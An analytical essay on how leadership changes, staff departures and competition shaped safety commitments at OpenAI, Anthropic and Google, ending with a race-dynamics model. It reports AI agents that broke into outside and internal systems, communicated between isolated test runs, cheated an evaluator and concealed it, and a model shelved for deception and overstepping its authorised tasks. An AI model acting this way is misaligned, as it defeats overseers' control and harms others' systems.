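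Concern about Altman's candour is the best-supported motive for his removal, and his treatment of other executives seems to have contributed. Safety mattered mainly because the directors thought they couldn't oversee a dangerous technology using information they did not trust. They do not seem to have had a cautious plan for OpenAI, so it would be a mistake to treat the crisis as a vote on how cautious the company should be, or Altman's return as a defeat for such a plan.

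### The year before and the year after

No safety policy changed during the five days of the crisis, so comparing the surrounding two years is more informative, provided the comparison separates what began after the crisis from what was already happening.

| | Year before the dismissal | Year after the return | Already under way in November 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | An AI policy researcher and OpenAI's chief scientist among them | At first mainly business leaders; a specialist in AI safety from August 2024 | No |
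| Published policies | Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | First Preparedness Framework, December 2023; Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The framework was; the Seoul commitments came later |
| Safety teams | Superalignment created in July 2023, Preparedness in October | Superalignment disbanded in May 2024, AGI Readiness late in the year | Unclear |
| Main releases | ChatGPT, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o, o1-preview | The move towards products was |

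The change of directors is the clearest effect of the crisis. Messages about the candidates, which GeekWire published with most of the names restored, show what Altman and Microsoft's executives wanted in a director. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Other candidates included former executives of Netflix, Airbnb and Xerox. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's candidates had a background in safety, he replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

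Microsoft was consulted on the new board but did not choose it alone. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored them. Summers became a director even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called him "too risky". Nobody in those conversations was looking for a director who would challenge Altman on safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that she was concerned because the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

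New directors in 2024 partly made up for the loss of Toner and McCauley. In March, Altman rejoined the board together with three new directors, among them Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies the safety and robustness of AI systems, joined in August and now chairs the board's safety committee. So nine months after the crisis the board had at least as much technical knowledge of safety as Toner and McCauley had brought to it, but D'Angelo was the only director who had shown a willingness to dismiss Altman. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* (Olson, 2026), published in April 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson judged that there was little chance of another such dismissal and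 wrote that the new members were putting the company under more pressure to deliver returns to investors.

### The first Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, labelled a beta, on 18 December 2023, less than four weeks after Altman's return under a new board. The work had begun before the crisis, under Altman and the old board. OpenAI had announced the Preparedness team in October 2023 and given it the task of writing a "risk-informed development policy". Madry, who led the team, was among those who resigned on the first day of the crisis and later came back.

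The framework also went considerably further than the company's earlier promises. OpenAI would test its most capable models in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and a model's ability to act autonomously. It would rate the risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. The overall rating was the highest rating in any area. OpenAI could release a model only if its overall rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower.

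Suppose a model rated low for cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy, but high for biological threats. Its overall rating would be high. OpenAI could keep working on it but not release it, unless new safeguards brought the biological rating down to medium. The company promised to repeat the tests each time the effective computing power used in training doubled, so that a dangerous ability would not appear unnoticed between two tests. (The 2025 revision changed both the list of risks and the ratings.)

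Like the 2025 version, the framework let the board reverse management's decisions. This gave the new directors a formal power over releases a month after their predecessors had failed to make their most important decision, the removal of the chief executive, hold. In practice, the new power has the same weakness as the power to remove him. A board that wanted to stop a release would depend on management for the test results and on employees to carry out its order, and it might face opposition from an investor who wanted the product on sale.

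OpenAI would probably have adopted a framework even if the crisis had never happened. Anthropic had published its own policy in September 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, though neither had changed its chief executive. The British government had also asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and Altman had approved the team before the board dismissed him.

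### Teams, products and money

The crisis's effect on the safety teams is harder to judge. Sutskever's absence was a direct result of the crisis and may have worsened the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power. But Kahn's sources disagreed about this, and OpenAI's products also needed more chips every month. Campbell testified that the company was already becoming less focused on research and more on products during her years there. The crisis may well have sped up the Superalignment team's decline, but the evidence does not show that the crisis started it.

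OpenAI was under commercial pressure before the removal. In notes from 2022, Murati wrote that the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's executives wanted to see that figure before investing up to $10 billion more. Microsoft made the investment in January 2023, and that same month Nadella asked Altman when ChatGPT would have a paid version.

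OpenAI's releases show no sharp change either. In March 2023, the company published a report on GPT-4's risks alongside the model. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish the corresponding report, with ratings under the new framework, until August. That delay suggests a decline in openness, but OpenAI published the ratings for o1-preview, a model designed to reason at length before answering, on the day of its release in September 2024. Murati's testimony about the internal safety board, if correct, also indicates that there were already problems with safety practices in 2023. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, days before his dismissal.

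The crisis most clearly changed who could restrain OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI strengthened its written safety promises the following month, but mostly for reasons that predated the crisis. Its resources for long-term safety research seem to have shrunk, and the loss of Sutskever is one of several likely causes.

### If the removal had stood

If the directors had refused to give way, many of the staff would probably have gone to Microsoft, which had the legal papers ready, had estimated the cost and could provide the computers. But the 745 signatures are only an upper limit on how many would have gone. Sutskever signed but did not want OpenAI to collapse, and others may have signed because they expected never to have to leave. Google, Anthropic and xAI would also have been recruiting. Nadella was worried about losing people to these rivals, and testified that he "wanted to hang on to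 the band", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

Much of the research could also have moved to Microsoft, whose 2023 agreement gave it broad access to OpenAI's technology and exclusive rights to sell products based on it. The new team would not have had to start from nothing, though it would surely have lost some months to the move. Later investment would probably have gone to the new team. OpenAI would have kept its name, its existing models and its nonprofit board, but it would have depended on Microsoft, by then its former staff's employer, for computing power.

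A move to Microsoft would have preserved some of OpenAI's safety commitments, but not necessarily others. Microsoft had no obligation to repeat OpenAI's promise of computing power for the Superalignment team. The voluntary commitments that both companies signed in July 2023 would have covered the new team. The Preparedness work might also have survived, since Madry had already left in support of Altman. But Altman would have answered to Nadella, and Nadella to a board with ordinary duties to shareholders, and no nonprofit would have had authority over them, even in theory.

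A smaller OpenAI under Shear might have been more cautious. In September 2023, before he had any prospect of the job, Shear wrote that if AI development was moving at a speed of 10, he would like to see it at 1 or 2. Altman, who held the same post within a week of Shear, was then promoting rapid commercial growth. This difference is the best evidence in the episode that the choice of leader matters a great deal. But Shear also wanted the board's support for continuing to sell products, and he would have had little influence over the most advanced models if the people who built them had left. His preferences would have mattered most if the employees had been bluffing about leaving and stayed to work for him.

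The proposed merger with Anthropic would have put OpenAI's models under a company that already had a published safety framework, and would have removed one competitor from the race. But Amodei declined, Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" about it, and Microsoft could probably have used its rights over mergers to block it. Even if Anthropic had agreed, the employees who had refused to work for Shear could have refused to work for Amodei.

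## What changes when a company's head of safety leaves?

The 2023 crisis sidelined Ilya Sutskever, one of the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team. Other senior safety staff had left the company before him, and many more have left since. The effect of losing a head of safety is harder to see than that of replacing a chief executive, because a head of safety usually controls safety tests and recommendations but not the budget or model releases.

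When a head of safety leaves, safety work may weaken because the team loses an advocate and sometimes the colleagues who follow. The departure may also be a sign that safety work had already weakened, since people tend to resign after they have lost an argument. If staff or computing power was shrinking, or policies were weakening, before the departure, it is more likely a symptom than a cause, though it can be both. The person who leaves may also take their priorities to a rival.

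### The group that founded Anthropic

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. He had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. His sister Daniela Amodei, the vice-president of safety and policy, also left, as did the policy director, Jack Clark, and several researchers and engineers. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) lists one of those engineers, Ben Mann, among the co-founders of Anthropic. The group had run a large part of OpenAI's research as well as its safety policy, so the company lost more than it would have if only its head of safety had left.

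Dario Amodei has said that the group believed models would keep improving with more computing power, and that making them safe would take something besides scale. He has also said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own. He gave these explanations years later, while running a competitor.

OpenAI had no frontier safety framework at the time, so the departures could not weaken one. Jan Leike came from DeepMind in January 2021 to take over leadership of OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Early in 2022, he and his colleagues published a method of training language models on human feedback that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. Safety research at OpenAI therefore continued after the departures, although they may have slowed it for a year or so.

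The larger effect was outside OpenAI. Anthropic, which had published a safety framework three months before OpenAI did, became an alternative employer for people unhappy at OpenAI. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over the alignment work from him, followed in August. Several more former OpenAI employees had made the same move by July 2026, when *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported another exit.

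If a researcher leaves OpenAI and does the same work at Anthropic with more computing power, the field may be better off. But OpenAI then loses the people most likely to object to a hasty release, and Anthropic's growth adds to the competition that leads companies to rush. Safety-minded people founded Anthropic, but staff have resigned from it too. Mrinank Sharma, the head of its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic that September. Similar complaints at two rivals suggest that some of the pressure comes from the industry and not from any one company's leaders.

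### The Superalignment team

Sutskever and Leike had about 20 people and a promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, but no authority over releases. Both left in May 2024, within days of each other. Sutskever praised OpenAI's progress and went on to found Safe Superintelligence, a company devoted entirely to building superintelligence safely. Leike was much more critical. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he said "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" over the past years. A Chinese account of the departures, 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), adds that Leike had long disagreed with management and wanted far more resources put into preparing for future models.

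The figures support his complaint. Tech Brew, summarising *The New Yorker*'s investigation, puts the real share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Even under the undemanding reading of the promise, 5% a year, the team would have received more than twice as much. However, the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and OpenAI kept buying chips. If its computing power had doubled by early 2024, 2% of the new total would have equalled 4% of the old one, still less than 5%.

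This shortage and some of the other departures came before the two leaders resigned, so Leike's resignation was mainly a symptom of existing problems. Daniel Kokotajlo had left by April. William Saunders, a member of the Superalignment team, had also left because, he said, he did not want to work for "the Titanic of AI" (Tangermann, *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*).

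Leike's departure also had consequences of its own. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups, with more than three years left on the four-year promise. OpenAI had promised the chips to the team, so once the team was gone, nobody was left to claim them. If Leike had stayed, the shortage would probably have continued, but abolishing the team would have been more awkward for OpenAI. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports that Kokotajlo counted about 16 people working on AGI safety by August 2024, down from about 30. He is a critic of the company, and the decline he describes includes people who left before Leike.

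OpenAI did not weaken its written policy while it was losing people from its long-term research. The Preparedness Framework stayed in force, and the board added formal oversight by setting up a safety committee less than two weeks after Leike's resignation, although Altman was at first a member.

The end of the AGI Readiness team that autumn shows more clearly how one departure can lead to others. Miles Brundage, its senior adviser, resigned in October after six years at OpenAI, and the company distributed his team among other departments. Rosie Campbell then left, telling colleagues that with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she could pursue the same mission more effectively elsewhere. But Brundage had advised executives and the board without any decision-making power, so OpenAI lost advice and research but not a check on its releases.

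### Heidecke and the merger with research

Johannes Heidecke had much more operational responsibility than Leike. He joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that his work covered the alignment of OpenAI's models and the tests for dangerous capabilities that the Preparedness Framework requires. In July 2026 he told staff that he was leaving.

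OpenAI had by then reorganised Heidecke's teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that they would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Chen wrote in a memo obtained by WIRED that the demands on safety were growing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner. A spokesperson argued that sound safety decisions depend on understanding a model's abilities and that sound research decisions depend on understanding the risks, which explained the merger but not why Heidecke was leaving.

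There is a reasonable case for the merger. If a company tests a model only after training has finished, it may have only a few weeks to deal with a problem that began months earlier. Safety staff who work alongside researchers can notice the problem sooner and change the training. The drawback is a loss of independence. When one vice-president is responsible for both research progress and safety, she may settle a conflict between them before the chief executive or the board hears of it. For this reason, banks usually separate the people who take risks from those who measure them.

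Stan points out that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. In February 2026 OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo describes as the apparent successor to Superalignment. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July, days before the news about Heidecke. In both cases the reorganisation came before the resignation, so these departures cannot have caused the changes. Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, left the same month. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, also left after less than a year.

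On the first explanation, losing so many experienced people should have reduced OpenAI's safety work that summer. It probably did some damage, because new managers need time to learn which warnings to trust. But the company devoted more computing power to safety, not less. By August its new monitoring was using about 20% of its computing power, roughly the share it had promised to Superalignment and never delivered. OpenAI's agents had just broken into parts of another company's systems, which was a stronger argument for monitoring than any head of safety could have made. Monitoring doesn't replace Superalignment's work, however, because it catches AI agents that misbehave today, while Superalignment was trying to solve a problem that had not yet arrived.

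### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, about two months after the merger, OpenAI cancelled a major release, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds. OpenAI had designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help, and it was due in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. The company confirmed the cancellation on 28 September, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Jain, by then described as OpenAI's safety chief, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it fell short of company standards, as The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) states that the model fell short in alignment tests,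 and that the *Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

It is unclear whether the launch was cancelled because Jain had replaced Heidecke as safety chief. A strict new chief might bring about a cancellation, but under OpenAI's rules Jain could only recommend one, and the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated. She had also risen inside the same organisation as Heidecke, and under Mukunda's theory of filtration two such people should judge a model in much the same way. To show that the change of chief mattered, we would need evidence that Heidecke would have let the model through, or that Jain persuaded a reluctant Altman to cancel the launch.

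The merger probably doesn't explain the cancellation either. If it had worked as Chen intended, researchers should have caught the deception during training, before anyone planned an October launch. The merger may not have had time to work, since OpenAI had probably made many of the decisions about this model before July. Still, the cancellation is evidence against the strongest fear about the merger, that a safety team inside a research division could never stop a release.

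That leaves the summer's incidents, which fit the details best. The earlier agents had overstepped their limits, and GPT-6.1 Astra had trouble keeping to what its users had authorised. Once the first failure was public, any head of safety would have had a strong argument against releasing a model with a similar fault. Altman also had his own reasons to accept that argument, since OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

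Shelving the model was also unlikely to make OpenAI fall behind its competitors. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and on 28 August it had begun training a significantly more powerful model, according to Fortune (2026). The incidents probably explain most of the decision, though the evidence is circumstantial and an experienced safety team still had to find the fault. A better test of the new chief and the new structure would be a model that failed in a year without such incidents, when a rival was ahead and OpenAI had nothing ready to replace it.

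### A resignation over culture

Within a week of that decision, on 3 October 2026, David Robinson, who had recently resigned, published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in *The Atlantic*. He had led the safety team's transparency work, helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, though he had not been head of safety. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

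Robinson criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow with the systems' capabilities. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that in three and a half years he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe.

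OpenAI replied that it does "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports this, and *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) describes the company as pausing training at the time of the essay. However, one cancelled release does not answer Robinson's objection, because a company that catches one bad model in its final tests could still be relying on those tests to catch every bad model.

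Robinson did not blame his colleagues. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him calling them smart and hard-working. His essay is unusual evidence about leaders because it describes capable people producing a result he considers unsafe. The essay does not clear Altman of responsibility, because a chief executive has more influence than anyone over how fast a company works and whom it hires. Robinson had hired a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak out was his alone.

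It is too early to tell how Robinson's departure will affect OpenAI's safety reports. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, so the reports should continue, but the law cannot guarantee that his successor will be as thorough or frank. Robinson wondered whether he should have stayed and fought for bigger changes. He wrote that he and his colleagues had been "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider any, and that much of the incentive for safety would have to come from outside the company.

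## Why have companies changed their safety commitments under the same leaders?

David Robinson's view is that much of the incentive for safety must come from outside the company. If outside pressure matters more than who is in charge, companies should change their commitments even under the same leaders. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each loosened an important commitment between February 2025 and February 2026 without changing their chief executives, and each cited competition as a reason. In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who had led Anthropic and OpenAI through those changes, called for the whole industry to slow down. A change of leader cannot explain any of this, but the leaders' own choices still might.

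### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google made its pledge in 2018, after an outcry over Project Maven, a contract to supply AI to the US Department of Defense. Google let the contract lapse, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Sundar Pichai, who was already chief executive and still is, published a list of things the company would not build. The list, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, covered weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms".

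On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The new promise describes how Google will make any product instead of ruling some products out. This is much harder for outsiders to check, because they could in principle have found out whether Google was building a weapon, but now they have to establish whether its oversight is "appropriate".

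Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, gave the company's reasons in a blog post. They described a "global competition" for AI leadership in a complicated geopolitical landscape, according to Fortune (2025), and argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. The new principles appeared just weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration, according to a separate Fortune (2025) report. If the new administration influenced the decision, a change of leadership in Washington mattered even though Google's own leaders had not changed.

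Pichai both made this promise and presided over its removal, so a change of leader cannot explain the reversal. The pressure on him, however, changed between 2018 and 2025. In 2018 it came largely from people who objected to military work, including many of Google's own employees. By 2025 Google faced strong competitors in AI and a government that wanted American companies to win. Pichai may also have changed his mind for reasons of his own, but he seems to have followed the strongest pressure both times.

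### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the company could release a model only if its risk rating, with safeguards, was medium or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about its competitors. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, and it must stay more protective than the other developer.

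OpenAI presented the clause as a way to respond to shifts among frontier developers. A reasonable argument for it is that if criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model inconvenience honest customers and prevent few attacks. But this argument becomes stronger as the rival becomes more careless. Suppose three companies rate their safeguards at 8 out of 10 and a fourth releases a similar model with safeguards of 2. Under a clause like OpenAI's, that release could allow each of the other three to go down to just above 2, provided it judged that its own change added little to the overall risk.

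*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several of the 12 developers it studied measured their risks relative to competitors', and warned that this could let standards weaken across the industry. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, was among those who responded when the clause came out, according to Fortune (2025). The article also reports criticism of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through its rules on model behaviour and political campaigning.

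The 2025 revision also made some commitments stricter. OpenAI promised more detailed reports on its safeguards and required safeguards for models at the Critical level during development, not just before release. It must also publicly announce any use of the clause on rivals. The revision gave OpenAI's leaders more room to respond to competition but did not immediately lower safeguards.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

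Anthropic's change is the most revealing of the three because the company had emphasized its original commitment so strongly. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, Anthropic called this perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels.

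Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company describes a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all showed restraint but nobody gains by doing so alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

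In a separate explanation, Anthropic gave three more specific reasons. The first was that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. By the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. Rivals and governments are hard to persuade to stop on evidence like this.

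The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models became more dangerous, but the US government had come to favour competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company might be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting models from theft, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Only the political reason is mainly about other people's behaviour, and ambiguous tests would have been a problem for Anthropic even if it had no competitors.

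The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither covers the situation Anthropic said it was worried about, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. This is much weaker than a promise to pause, because it leaves the decision to whoever is running the company at the time.

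According to Semafor, one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". However, the policy states that a situation in which a careful developer pauses while reckless ones race on "has not yet arisen". Anthropic was therefore preparing for competitive pressure that it expected later. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything.

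### The summer and autumn of 2026

The pressure towards caution came from an accident. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training AI agents and testing their hacking abilities on its own systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body set up by the UN General Assembly, later investigated, and Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise its findings. Without a human directing the individual steps, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, compromised some of OpenAI's own, and communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

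OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI then rebuilt the service involved and deleted the message board the agents had used to communicate. A few days after testing resumed, the agents had made another one. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

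On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and did not resign, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10%.

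Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" (Brewster, 2026). Elon Musk and Hassabis backed the call, though Hassabis said the details still needed work. Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Amodei could have held the same view before and after the accident. In an essay in January 2026, a month before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, he argued that the rewards of AI were so large that nobody inside the race could be trusted to slow it down, in the words of Quartz. Someone who thinks that a company can't usefully slow down alone has a reason to drop a promise to do so in February and to ask everyone to slow down together in September. The accident and Coxon's resignation did make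 other people more willing to listen. Anthropic had also just revealed that people were using its chatbot, Claude, in attempts to create biological weapons, which made the danger easier to explain.

It is also fairly easy for a company to agree that everyone should slow down, since this does not commit it to going first. Access for evaluators was a definite promise, but it does not in itself slow anyone down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) judged that the agreement would be harder to put into practice than to reach, and Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. One of them was President Trump, who blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei himself wrote that the perceived need to stay ahead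 of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that he thought stronger global agreements were unlikely.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a way to make precise Anthropic's claim that slowing down alone would achieve little. It models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses its level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

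A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose every team has chosen the same level of safety, and one of them considers reducing it by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the benefit is ε × *s* × *e*/μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if it does win, which happens one time in *n*, so the cost is ε/*n*. Teams will keep cutting safety until the benefit and the cost are equal, which happens when

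*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*).

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

A fierce race with μ = 0.5 and *e* = 1 shows how much difference one leader could make. With five teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.5/5 = 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 90%. Suppose one team gets a new leader who insists on complete safety, and the other teams know it. That team can no longer win, because its best possible score is −0.5 and every other team will score higher. The remaining four still compete with each other, so they choose 0.5/4 = 0.125, and the risk only falls to 87.5%.

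With two teams, each starts at a safety level of 0.5/2 = 0.25, and the risk of disaster is 75%. If one team now insists on complete safety, the other can beat it without taking as much risk. The other team's best choice is a safety level of about 0.774, which still gives it about an 85% chance of winning. A disaster happens only if that team wins and its AI then fails, so the risk is 0.85 × (1 − 0.774), or about 19%.

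| Number of teams | Risk of disaster if all race | Risk if one team insists on complete safety |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 90% | 87.5% |
| Two | 75% | 19% |

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model only for teams that all behave alike, and the last column applies their assumptions to a race in which one team behaves differently. Most of the improvement in the two-team race comes from the other team relaxing, which it will do only if it knows that its competitor has slowed down and believes that this will last. This gives a cautious leader a good reason to make a public commitment that is difficult to withdraw. It also suggests that such a commitment achieves little when several other companies are close behind.

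In the model, if everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. A team that is further ahead can therefore be more careful. Similarly, Anthropic promises in its new policy to delay when it is clearly in front. Lower enmity also increases safety. With five teams and the same μ, reducing *e* from 1 to 0.1 would lead every team to choose complete safety. Enmity depends partly on who is in charge, so leaders who trusted each other could make a large difference together, even if none of them could alone.

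The model leaves out a lot, some of which Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. Real companies have rough information about each other, dislike some rivals more than others, and adjust their behaviour over time instead of settling on one level of safety. The model also has a single finish line, so no team can learn from a smaller accident along the way, as OpenAI did in 2026. It has no regulator who could impose the same rules on everyone, and each team acts as one person, with no board or staff who might object. It assumes that safety always slows a team down, but business customers may prefer an AI system that does not break into other people's computers. The percentages are therefore not estimates of the danger from AI. The useful result is the comparison between the two rows of the table, which would come out the same way for many other values of μ and *e*.

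### Could someone else have refused?

Even if competition between AI developers encouraged these changes, someone had to approve each one. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Amodei therefore had to help propose the change and was not simply outvoted. Pichai and Altman were almost certainly involved in their companies' decisions too. Another person in any of these posts might have refused, so competition alone may not explain the changes.

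Some of the evidence supports this objection. Anthropic conceded that the feared situation had not arisen, so a different chief executive could have kept the promise for at least a while longer. Google gave up the Maven contract in 2018 and remained one of the leading AI companies, so refusing profitable work need not ruin a company. The companies also loosened their commitments to different degrees. OpenAI has to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to, whereas Google replaced specific prohibitions with general principles. Leaders evidently had some room to decide how far to go, though the comparison is rough because the three commitments covered such different things.

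On the other side, three very different leaders gave similar reasons for the changes within 13 months. Amodei's case is the strongest evidence, because he should have been the least likely of the three to give way. He had left OpenAI to pursue his own vision, and his company presented itself as the careful one. Probably no realistic successor would have refused either. A board member publicly defended the change, describing the rule the company was giving up as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Hubinger shared Coxon's fears and stayed. People who would rather stop than race tend to leave companies like these or never join them, so a board would find few of them among the candidates for chief executive.

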